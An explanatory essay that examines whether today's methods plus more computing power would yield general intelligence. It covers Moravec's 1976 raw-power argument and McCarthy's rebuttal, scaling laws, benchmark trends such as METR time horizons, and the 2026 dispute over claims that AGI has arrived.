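# Could general intelligence be built today with enough computing power, and what would still be missing?

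## What the claim says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can learn and carry out a very wide range of tasks about as well as a human, rather than just one, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Researchers disagree about what existing computers lack to reach AGI. Some think the only thing missing is computing power, and that existing methods would produce AGI on a big enough computer. They mostly mean the methods behind large language models (LLMs), the networks inside chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word.

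The claim sounds like a single proposition, but people use it for at least three.

1. With unlimited computing power, some procedure that researchers can already write down would be generally intelligent (the "unlimited" reading).
2. Today's methods would suffice with some large but finite increase in computing power (the "scale-up" reading).
3. The chips that now exist would suffice if somebody put them all to this one use (the "existing-chips" reading).

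### Compute, and what it means to be short of it

"Compute" is the field's shorthand for computing power. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. The size of a job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip that performs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s completes about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations in a day, and ten thousand such chips complete about $8.6 \times 10^{25}$ in a hundred days. People compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a difference of twelve orders of magnitude is a factor of a trillion.

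Training compute is the computation needed once to produce a system, and running compute is the computation needed each time someone uses it. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each word-piece of training text, and running it takes about two per parameter for each word-piece it reads or writes. A model with $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ word-pieces of training text would therefore take about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, but only $2 \times 10^{12}$ for each further word-piece. So a computer large enough to train a model can run a great many copies of it. A system can still have enough training compute but too little running compute, or the reverse. For example, a robot that has to catch a falling cup must compute its response within a fraction of a second, and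 a longer training run does not speed up the chip it carries.

A binding constraint is the input whose increase, with everything else held fixed, would bring the result. Someone making pancakes with a sack of flour, a litre of milk and one egg could make more with a second egg, but not with a second sack of flour. The claim that compute is the binding constraint on general intelligence means that more compute alone would produce it. But more than one input can be short, and if the cook lacks both eggs and milk, getting more of only one won't help. One input can also sometimes replace another. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that chess programs use large amounts of computation in place of understanding, and that better-understood mechanisms would play as well with far less computation. Improvements in methods that get the same result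 from less compute are called algorithmic progress, and they make "more compute" and "better ideas" partly interchangeable.

### How the known methods work

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers (the pixels of a picture, codes for the words of a sentence), multiplies them by its parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this layer after layer until it outputs numbers. Training starts from random parameters. The network makes a prediction, and a loss function turns the error into a single number $L$. For a language model $L$ is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. The training program then uses calculus to find which way to change each parameter $w$ to lower $L$, and takes a small step in that direction: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where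 $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It repeats this across an enormous number of examples. The network picks up whatever grammar and geography it has learned because they lower the error, without anyone programming them in. In most deployed systems the parameters stay fixed after training.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need to be given correct answers. An agent, which may be a program or a robot, senses its situation and acts, and a reward function scores what happens to it. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into actions, and is now usually a trained network. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. Later rewards often count for somewhat less, in which case the quantity to maximise is the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1. In practice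 the agent tries different actions, and the algorithm makes those that preceded high reward more likely. The reward may arrive long after the action that led to it, which makes it hard to know which actions to reinforce. Somebody also has to write the reward function, which is easy for chess (one point for a win) and fairly easy for programming, where code either passes its tests or fails them.

### Who would accept which reading

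Theorists who study AIXI, an idealised agent that needs infinite computation, would accept the unlimited reading, at least on their own definition of intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin would resist a crude version of it. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he points out that a large enough look-up table could give a fitting reply to any typed input without being at all intelligent. He grants that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe but considers this beside the point. On his view, unlimited resources could produce all of the behaviour without any intelligence. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, raises a different objection, that general intelligence also has evolutionary, legal and economic preconditions that continued scaling cannot meet by itself. Bakshi, a lawyer, lists twenty-three such constraints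 but calls them candidates and allows that some may reduce to others, so the argument falls well short of a proof.

Most of the public argument concerns the scale-up reading, and two heads of large laboratories come close to affirming it. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a blog post that collects remarks by laboratory heads, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said everything visible today suggests general intelligence will happen, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic extrapolated by eye from the rate of improvement to 2026 or 2027. Neither remark quite amounts to the scale-up reading, because the improvement comes from better methods as well as bigger computers. The same post reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks one or two big innovations may still be necessary.

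Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, goes further. In a November 2025 podcast interview reported by CTech, he denied that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything and described ideas as a bigger problem than compute. He later clarified, according to The Decoder (2025), that scaling will keep bringing improvements but "something important" will still be missing. Someone could agree with him about a hundredfold increase, which is two orders of magnitude, and still believe in the scale-up reading at six or twelve orders of magnitude.

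The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the claim more flatly. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argues that pure scaling has failed to produce AGI after about half a trillion dollars of investment. Believers in scale rely on scaling laws, measured regularities by which a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and model size grow. In remarks that appear in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Marcus answers that these laws are empirical observations, not properties of the universe. That's true, and it limits what either side can conclude. The laws may break beyond the range where they have held, and a failure to produce AGI within that range doesn't show what further scaling would do.

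The existing-chips reading doesn't specify which methods the chips would run. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He would have accepted the existing-chips reading but denied that anyone had the program. He also reported that most AI researchers of the time thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that some thought much faster computers were necessary as well. If one adds "with today's methods", the existing-chips reading becomes a special case of the scale-up reading, with the increase capped at what all the world's chips could deliver together, which is far less than a trillionfold. It is then the strongest of the three claims and entails the other two. The weaker claims don't entail the stronger ones, since a proof that infinite compute would suffice gives no reason to expect general intelligence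 from an enormous but finite amount.

Anyone who believes that AGI has already arrived has to accept the bold form of the existing-chips reading, because in their view a fraction of the existing chips was enough. A surprising number of people now believe that AGI has arrived, and whether they are right depends heavily on what they mean by AGI.

### What "general intelligence" includes

McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and attributed it in varying degrees to people, many animals and some machines. Under Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's similar, well-known formal definition (2007), an agent is intelligent to the extent that it achieves goals across a broad range of environments. In 2019, François Chollet proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills from little experience. His proposal poses a problem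 for the claim that enough computing power would produce general intelligence today, because a machine that gets its skills by reading everything partly fails his test, however many skills it ends up with. Joscha Bach, a veteran of AGI research, makes a similar complaint in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, saying that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to devour the whole Internet.

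*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed of the purely cognitive definitions. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it derives ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each domain counts for ten percent of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

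GPT-5's scores were very uneven across abilities. It took the full ten points in mathematics and in reading and writing, but got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. GPT-4 had also scored zero there, even though the overall score doubled between the two models. This hints that some abilities improve with scale and others don't, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI also changed its methods between the two, and both models are now old.

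Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors". The closest their scheme comes to bodily skill is moving a pointer such as a virtual mouse.

Older definitions of general intelligence included physical tasks. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI initially meant an autonomous computer that could do any human task, including making a cup of coffee and fixing a car, but most of the field narrowed the definition as robotics lagged behind. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car. The same article describes the "coffee test", often credited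 to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The choice of definition matters for the compute claim because enough compute to complete the cognitive list might still leave a machine unable to do physical tasks like these.

### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026 *Nature* published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They use a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and conclude that current LLMs meet it. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, the middle is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several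 fields, and the top is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that LLMs have reached the lower two tiers and that few humans reach the top one.

Much of the rest of their case is that a machine shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than a person. People misremember and confidently assert falsehoods, so a model's fabrications don't disqualify it. Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, so motor ability can't be a requirement. They concede that LLMs don't form their own goals and act only when a user sets a task, but they reply that an oracle that answers only when asked would still be intelligent.

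Readers at Daily Nous criticized the passage about bodies. Daniel Story noted that Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss motor control, a human ability, as an anthropocentric demand. Will Conner argued that the serious case for embodiment is about receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it, not about limbs. Hawking, an embodied man with purposes of his own, did that all his life. Both objections seem right. The Hawking example shows that a mind can do without most movement once it has developed, but leaves open how a mind develops.

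Marcus replied with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and his co-authors of confusing success on tests with the ability to handle new situations flexibly, which is what AGI originally meant. They cite an experiment in which LLMs and people judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The verdicts often agreed but came from different processes. When evidence was thin or mixed, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models kept giving confident classifications. The three also argue that current systems lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on humans to set up and correct their work.

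This disagreement is partly about what "general intelligence" means and partly about facts, and the facts have since changed. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that for him "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. It also reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, in the version of the test that treats all developers' models alike. That score bears directly on the ability to handle novelty, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues found lacking. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, still declined to call Astra AGI, Information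 Age reported.

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. The same article accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since he co-authored the Hendrycks definition and now points to a list of ten much harder tasks. In an earlier newsletter, Marcus defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. Because he requires reliability, a system that usually beats an untrained person wouldn't satisfy him, though it would satisfy Chen and his co-authors.

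*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, finds that the Hendrycks definition, a cognitive one, excludes autonomous agency but leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted. This question doesn't arise for animals, because they act without being prompted.

### A simple goal in a physical world

This is one reason to consider a more basic task alongside mathematics and programming. A robot, or a simulated creature with a realistic body, has only to keep finding food and stay unharmed. The goal can be stated in one line and requires no schooling. Insects can do this, so if a machine can't, the subject matter isn't what makes it difficult.

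Mathematics and programming suit the known training methods unusually well. People have written down vast amounts of both for a network to imitate. A computer can check many of the answers with little computation, so reinforcement learning has a clear reward, and a wrong attempt uses only a little electricity. The food-seeking agent has few of these advantages. There is no comparable record of the forces that an animal's muscles apply from moment to moment. Each physical trial takes real time and may break the robot, and the surroundings keep changing while the policy computes. The agent also has to keep going without instructions and balance its own needs, such as deciding whether it is hungry enough to risk crossing open ground. McCarthy remarked in 2007 that programs had some abilities that children develop only as teenagers but lacked some that two-year-olds have.

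Passing the task doesn't demonstrate general intelligence, since a fly can pass it and will never do algebra, and failing it proves nothing under a purely cognitive definition. The task is still useful for testing whether compute is what limits machines. If compute is the limit in every area, physical competence should improve with scale much as mathematical ability has. If physical competence lags while mathematical ability improves quickly, it must be limited by something else, perhaps data, ideas, or whatever evolution built into the animal before birth.

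There are three competing views about which ingredient of general intelligence is scarce. The first is that it is computing power, and that known methods would produce general intelligence with enough of it. The second is that existing hardware is ample and the missing ingredient is ideas. The third is that the hard part is what any animal has: control of a body, instincts, and drives that keep it pursuing simple goals.

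## The case that computing power is the main constraint

In May 1976 Hans Moravec, then a doctoral student at Stanford, argued in his essay *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that AI researchers had misjudged their main problem. He estimated that their computers were about a million times too weak, and complained that they looked for clever ways around the shortage instead of ending it. He faced the shortage in his own work, where he was trying to get a robot, the Stanford Cart, to find its way around with a camera. According to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese article on his career, the cart stood still for ten to fifteen minutes while the computer processed what the camera saw, then rolled forward a metre and stopped again.

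### Moravec's calculation

Moravec argued that engineers shouldn't expect intelligence to be terribly hard to build, since blind evolution produced it several times. Octopuses and humans descend from a common ancestor something like a hydra, with only a primitive net of nerves. Yet he describes a filmed octopus that, after many failed attempts, pulled the cork out of a sunken fishbowl and ate the lobster inside. Crows and ravens evolved their intelligence separately, in parts of the brain that mammals don't have. The intelligent species all have a large number of neurons. By his count, a slug has a thousand neurons and a bee has a million, while sight that forms images takes a billion and near-human intelligence about a hundred billion.

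To turn this into a requirement for computers, Moravec used the eye, because physiologists had studied its wiring in some detail. About a million nerve fibres run from the human eye to the brain, so he treated the eye's output as a picture of a million pixels. Neurons near the retina apply "simple operators" to this picture. Each operator is one elementary step of image processing carried out at every pixel, such as subtracting the average of the surrounding area to make edges stand out. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one such operator, so he supposed that it applies about a thousand of them to each picture. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, so the total is 10,000 operators a second, each applied to a million pixels.

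The PDP-10, a typical large computer in an AI laboratory at the time, needed at least ten seconds to apply one carefully coded operator to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. That is a sixteenth of a million pixels, so a million-pixel picture would take 160 seconds. The shortfall is then

$$10{,}000\ \text{operators per second} \times 160\ \text{seconds per operator} = 1.6\ \text{million}.$$

Moravec acknowledged that a computer doesn't need to apply every operator to every part of every picture. He reduced his estimate by roughly a factor of ten to account for this, and concluded that vision alone would take 100,000 PDP-10s.

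He also used a second method, based on information theory. He defined a machine's compute power as $\sum_i -p_i \log_2 p_i / t_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the machine moves next to state $i$ and $t_i$ is the time the move takes. By this measure, a PDP-10 has a compute power of at most about $10^7$ bits per second. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off once a millisecond, and got $4 \times 10^{13}$ bits per second. He described the difference as a factor of about a million.

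The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. The first assumes that the cortex does the same kind of work as the retina, just more of it. The second measures how unpredictably a machine can change state, whether or not the changes accomplish anything, so a device that produced random noise would score very well. Moravec himself called his assumptions "not unassailable", but he was only trying to get within an order of magnitude or two, and his numbers were reasonable for that purpose.

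The gap didn't discourage him, because the price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years and he expected cheap microprocessors to make it fall faster for a while. He concluded that a million dollars would buy human-equivalent computing power in about ten years, around 1986.

His favourite comparison was with powered flight. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but people found it very difficult with weak engines. With enough power, even a shingle will fly. Engineers refined their aerodynamics after they had some bad aeroplanes to learn from. He thought AI was in the same position, with "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" that were impractical only because computers were too weak.

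The history of flight supports Moravec only in part. Samuel Langley's full-size aircraft of 1903 had an engine of about 52 horsepower and fell into the Potomac. Nine days after its last attempt, the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower, having worked out how to steer. Moravec also gave human-powered flight as an example of an effort that was futile for lack of power, but in August 1977 a cyclist pedalled the very light *Gossamer Condor* around a mile-long course. An aeroplane needs some minimum power, but better design lowers that minimum a great deal.

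### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's doctorate, wrote a page of notes on the essay within the month, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted its conclusions, and wrote that even with a billion times the processing power of the day, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for, there was no guarantee that the current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision.

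Faster hardware has since provided a rough test of this. The PDP-10 executed about a million instructions a second, so a chip that performs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s does the work of about a billion of them. Nobody has obtained general intelligence by running the AI programs of 1976 on such a chip, though few people have tried. McCarthy was still right about the ideas of his time, because most of those programs consisted of rules and facts that their programmers had typed in, and running them faster doesn't add more.

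McCarthy next claimed that the computers of his time, with good enough programs, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. Nobody has written such a program or shown that it's impossible. Today's methods wouldn't work on those machines, because a PDP-10 would take about 23 days to produce each word or part of a word that a trillion-parameter model writes. McCarthy had an undiscovered program in mind, so his claim is hard to refute or act on.

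He called the statement about brute force "simply false". Whether it holds depends on the problem, and Moravec's "most" was a large overstatement. Chess did have a brute-force solution in 1976, which was to search through the possible moves as far ahead as the machine could. A program can look for a mathematical proof in the same way, by generating candidates and checking each one. But nobody in 1976 could have written a brute-force program for understanding a story, because nobody could say what the program should enumerate or how it should test for success.

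McCarthy's best argument was that if only speed were missing, Moravec could have demonstrated human-quality vision on a single photograph by running a computer overnight. If the visual system applies a thousand operators to a picture and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each, the PDP-10 could process one still picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy noted that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 would need only 32,000 seconds, or just under nine hours.

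He couldn't, because nobody knew which thousand operators to apply. Yet how researchers eventually found them supports Moravec's view. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network, later known as AlexNet, to name the main object in a photograph. The network learned the operators itself from 1.2 million labelled pictures, using roughly $5 \times 10^{17}$ operations. A PDP-10, at a million operations a second, would have needed about 16,000 years. A machine a million times faster would need about six days, which is close to what the training actually took on two gaming graphics cards.

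A factor of a million was therefore about right for a large step in machine vision, although human sight involves much more than naming the main object in a photograph. Besides the extra computing power, researchers needed a training procedure that they did not widely adopt until the 1980s, and a collection of labelled photographs that would have been very hard to assemble before the Web. Moravec discussed neither in his essay, and expected people to program his million processors by hand, in parallel versions of the languages Lisp and Algol.

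McCarthy also conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in computing power that Moravec proposed. Most people who quote the exchange leave out this prediction, though it has held up best. Moravec was right that AI would in practice need a huge increase in power, but McCarthy was also right that the increase wouldn't be sufficient.

### Moravec's later forecasts

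No human-equivalent machine had appeared by 1986, and Moravec tried again with better data in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated the brain at ten trillion operations a second, traced how much computation a dollar had bought since the days of clerks with pen and paper, and extended the curve. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, the curve showed that machines would match the brain's computing power about forty years later, in 2028. *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), an article based on Moravec's views, gives 2040 as the date for robots with human-level intelligence. A 1998 paper raised the requirement to 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or $10^{14}$ instructions a second, and forecast affordable machines of that power in the 2020s.

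Moravec gave several dates, which improved his chances of getting one right, but his 1988 forecast of hardware prices was good. He predicted that a thousand dollars would buy ten trillion operations a second by the 2030s. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) calls this forecast remarkably accurate. If anything, it was too cautious, since graphics cards costing less than a thousand dollars passed that speed before 2020.

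None of those cards became intelligent, which exposes a gap in the reasoning. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do what a brain does from moment to moment. The systems that now impress people got their abilities from training runs on thousands of chips over weeks or months, and an estimate based on the retina doesn't indicate how large such a run must be. Gwern's page has a revised list of questions for Moravec, drafted by the model GPT-5.5 Pro, which includes questions about this difference between training and running and about whether he underestimated the importance of Internet-scale data.

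Moravec declined to comment for about two decades. In April 2026, aged 77 and retired, he let the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans visit him, and *New York* magazine published a profile in July. Infobae reports that when asked whether his forecast still stood, Moravec said things were more or less on track and wouldn't take much longer. According to Huxiu, he also said his disagreement with McCarthy was the main reason he wrote his books and went on lecture tours.

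Moravec also said he had been wrong to expect advanced AI to consist of modules that engineers designed by hand, each with its own ability and permitted behaviour. Modern networks develop their abilities from data instead. In the 1980s Hinton was working on neural networks along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon University, but Moravec didn't take him seriously. The work looked to him like a cargo cult, in which people copy the outward shape of something they don't understand and expect it to work. He was astonished by how quickly such networks went on to pass for human in conversation.

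This error is bigger than it may sound. He believed in raw computing power and had an office near people working on the method that would turn it into ability, yet he rejected the method for lack of theory, much as his elders had rejected his own view. According to Infobae's summary, Kagan-Kans also finds the forecast's estimate of the brain's capacity dubious and notes that computing power has grown unevenly since 1988, but he calls the emphasis on computing power brilliant and says the prediction was accurate anyway. That last judgment seems premature, because the forecast is for 2028, and whether machines have reached human level by then will depend on the definition, as it did in the quarrel over GPT-6 Astra.

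### The bitter lesson

The best-known modern statement of the view is "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay published in 2019 by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton saw the same pattern several times in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first and is satisfying. Then computers get cheaper, and a general method that uses more computation overtakes those programs. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which annoyed people who had tried to encode how masters think. In Go, the winning approach combined search with learning from self-play. Statistical learning also became the leading approach in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation.

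In *Reflections on 2025*, a December 2025 essay, Samuel Albanie recalls spending months at Oxford designing specialised networks for computer vision. In early 2021 a simple system beat them because it used far more computation in its initial training. Albanie, who now evaluates AI models for a living, calls his position the Compute Theory of Everything. He bases it on a statement in Moravec's 1998 paper that AI programs generally get better about as quickly as the computers available to the people who write them. He expects no plateau, because the hardware due in the next few years far exceeds that of 2025.

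Albanie's most useful contribution is reviving Moravec's explanation for why AI disappointed people for so long. Computers improved enormously from about 1960 to 1990, but the machine available to a typical AI researcher stayed at about one MIPS because more researchers shared the money and each got a smaller machine. Moravec called this the big freeze. When researchers got workstations with hundreds of MIPS in the 1990s, ideas that people had written off began to work, and programs read text and recognised speech. This is better evidence for the importance of computing power than a list of successes would be, because the ideas stayed roughly the same while the power changed. The clearest example is neural networks, which were a minority interest when Moravec dismissed them and became the dominant approach once people could train large ones.

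But the networks that took over also had better ways of setting their starting parameters and better layouts of connections. And Sutton's lesson is about which kind of method wins as computation gets cheaper, not whether anyone has already found the method that leads to general intelligence. Sutton wrote the essay that believers in scale quote most often, but he doubts that anyone has found that method. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that large language models are a dead end because they imitate what people have written and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions.

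### Scaling laws

Scaling laws make the case quantitative. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that some of these regularities held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per word-piece, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of word-pieces in the training text. The first term is the lowest loss any model could reach, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

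Take their own model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion word-pieces. The second term comes to 0.084 and the third to 0.163, for a loss of about 1.94. Now make both the model and the text ten times larger. Training compute grows in proportion to $ND$, so this costs a hundred times as much. The two terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. So a hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the error that is removable at all. (A later re-analysis found that the fitted constants were somewhat off, which changes the details but not the general shape.)

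The improvement looks small when the loss is converted back into probabilities. A loss of 1.94 means that the model gave the correct next word-piece a probability of about 14 percent, on a geometric average. A loss of 1.81 means about 16 percent, and the floor corresponds to about 18 percent. A gain of two percentage points would not justify spending a hundred times as much if predicting the next word-piece were the goal in itself.

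"The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, gives the classic argument for why small reductions in a language model's prediction error matter. A network that learns to predict text can reduce its error quickly at first by learning which words are common, and then by learning grammar. After that, more and more of its remaining errors occur where the next word depends on something difficult. Following a proof helps it predict the last line, and keeping track of what a character in a novel knows helps it predict what she says next. The last small reductions in error therefore require the most interesting abilities. The hypothesis is that, once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can get ever more sophisticated behaviour by training larger versions on more data, without designing each ability.

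According to Huxiu, Gwern once thought that Moravec's curves resembled numerology, but later decided that Moravec had been right and nearly everyone else had been fooling themselves. The success of language models since 2020 is what one would expect if the scaling hypothesis were true. But the formula predicts only the loss, not which abilities appear at which loss. A network can also lower its loss by memorising many obscure facts, which would be much less useful than learning to reason but would look the same in $L$. People who believe in scale have to assume that at some point reasoning becomes the more efficient way to reduce the error, and that training will find it.

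The formula also implies a limit that enthusiasts for compute tend to overlook. If Chinchilla's text stays fixed while the number of parameters grows without bound, the second term vanishes, the third stays at 0.163, and the loss never falls below about 1.85. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would do worse than the model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text. On this formula, compute isn't the binding constraint by itself, since most of the benefit of more compute comes only when the text grows too.

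### Measured progress since 2023

Loss matters little in itself, so several groups measure what models can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, expresses ability as a length of time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers estimate how long a human expert would take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. For each AI, they then fit a curve that gives the probability of success as a function of that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success.

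In the table that METR (2026) published in January, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time of the original plot at four months.

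Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a statistical method that Albanie helped develop. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The compute used to train the largest models grew about four- or fivefold a year over much of this period, by Epoch's 2024 estimate.

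The individual estimates are less certain than they look on the charts. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AIs without METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. It finds that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AIs than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time therefore doesn't mean that the underlying progress is steady.

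METR's tasks may also differ from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that models can handle. He finds that the length of task models could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He grants that the abilities are impressive, but objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark the answers.

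METR addressed part of this in November with longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that such tasks give reinforcement learning no clear reward, and a larger training run doesn't supply one.

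Suppose, however, that the trends are exactly what they appear to be. They still wouldn't establish that compute caused them. Let physical compute grow by a constant factor each year, so that its logarithm rises by $c$ a year. Let improvements in methods save compute at a constant rate too, so that the logarithm of their effect rises by $m$ a year. What drives ability is then the sum,

$$\log(\text{effective compute}) = (c + m)\,t + \text{constant},$$

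and a chart of ability against the date shows only $c + m$. A chart of ability against compute doesn't help, since the newer models on it use better methods as well as larger computers. Developers have also bought and generated more and better training data over the same years. Any division of the credit between the three would fit the same line. This applies equally to people who put everything down to ideas.

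Better evidence would come from a period in which one input changed its pace and the others didn't. METR may have found one at Anthropic, where it had access to internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's report. On a benchmark index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration, and very tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to researchers' use of AI in their own work.

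Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to take much on trust. METR also warned that the index consists of easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at publicly released models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when METR includes internal models, which outsiders cannot examine.

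If the finding holds, it counts against a simple compute theory, because the pace of progress roughly doubled without a matching change in the growth of compute. It doesn't make compute unimportant, since training runs kept growing throughout and may account for much of the steady part of the improvement. More compute can now also lead to better methods indirectly, because the AI assistants that speed up researchers run on chips. Moravec foresaw something like this in 1976, when he wrote that powerful computers would first give researchers "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement".

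## The case that the hardware suffices and ideas are missing

In 2007, thirty-one years after his notes on raw power, McCarthy still held, against Moravec, that the computers of the 1970s had been fast enough and that nobody had known how to program them. He also argued that when people outperform computers at a task, or computers need huge amounts of computation to keep up, the programmers don't understand the mechanisms that do the task efficiently.

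He expected chess to support his view. By his account, beating a world champion by brute force took 200 million positions a second. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat one of the strongest conventional chess programs while examining only about 80,000 positions a second. But AlphaZero learned from millions of games against itself, not from any discovery at DeepMind about how masters think. DeepMind generated those games on thousands of specialised chips, so much of the reduction in computation during play depended on heavy computation during training.

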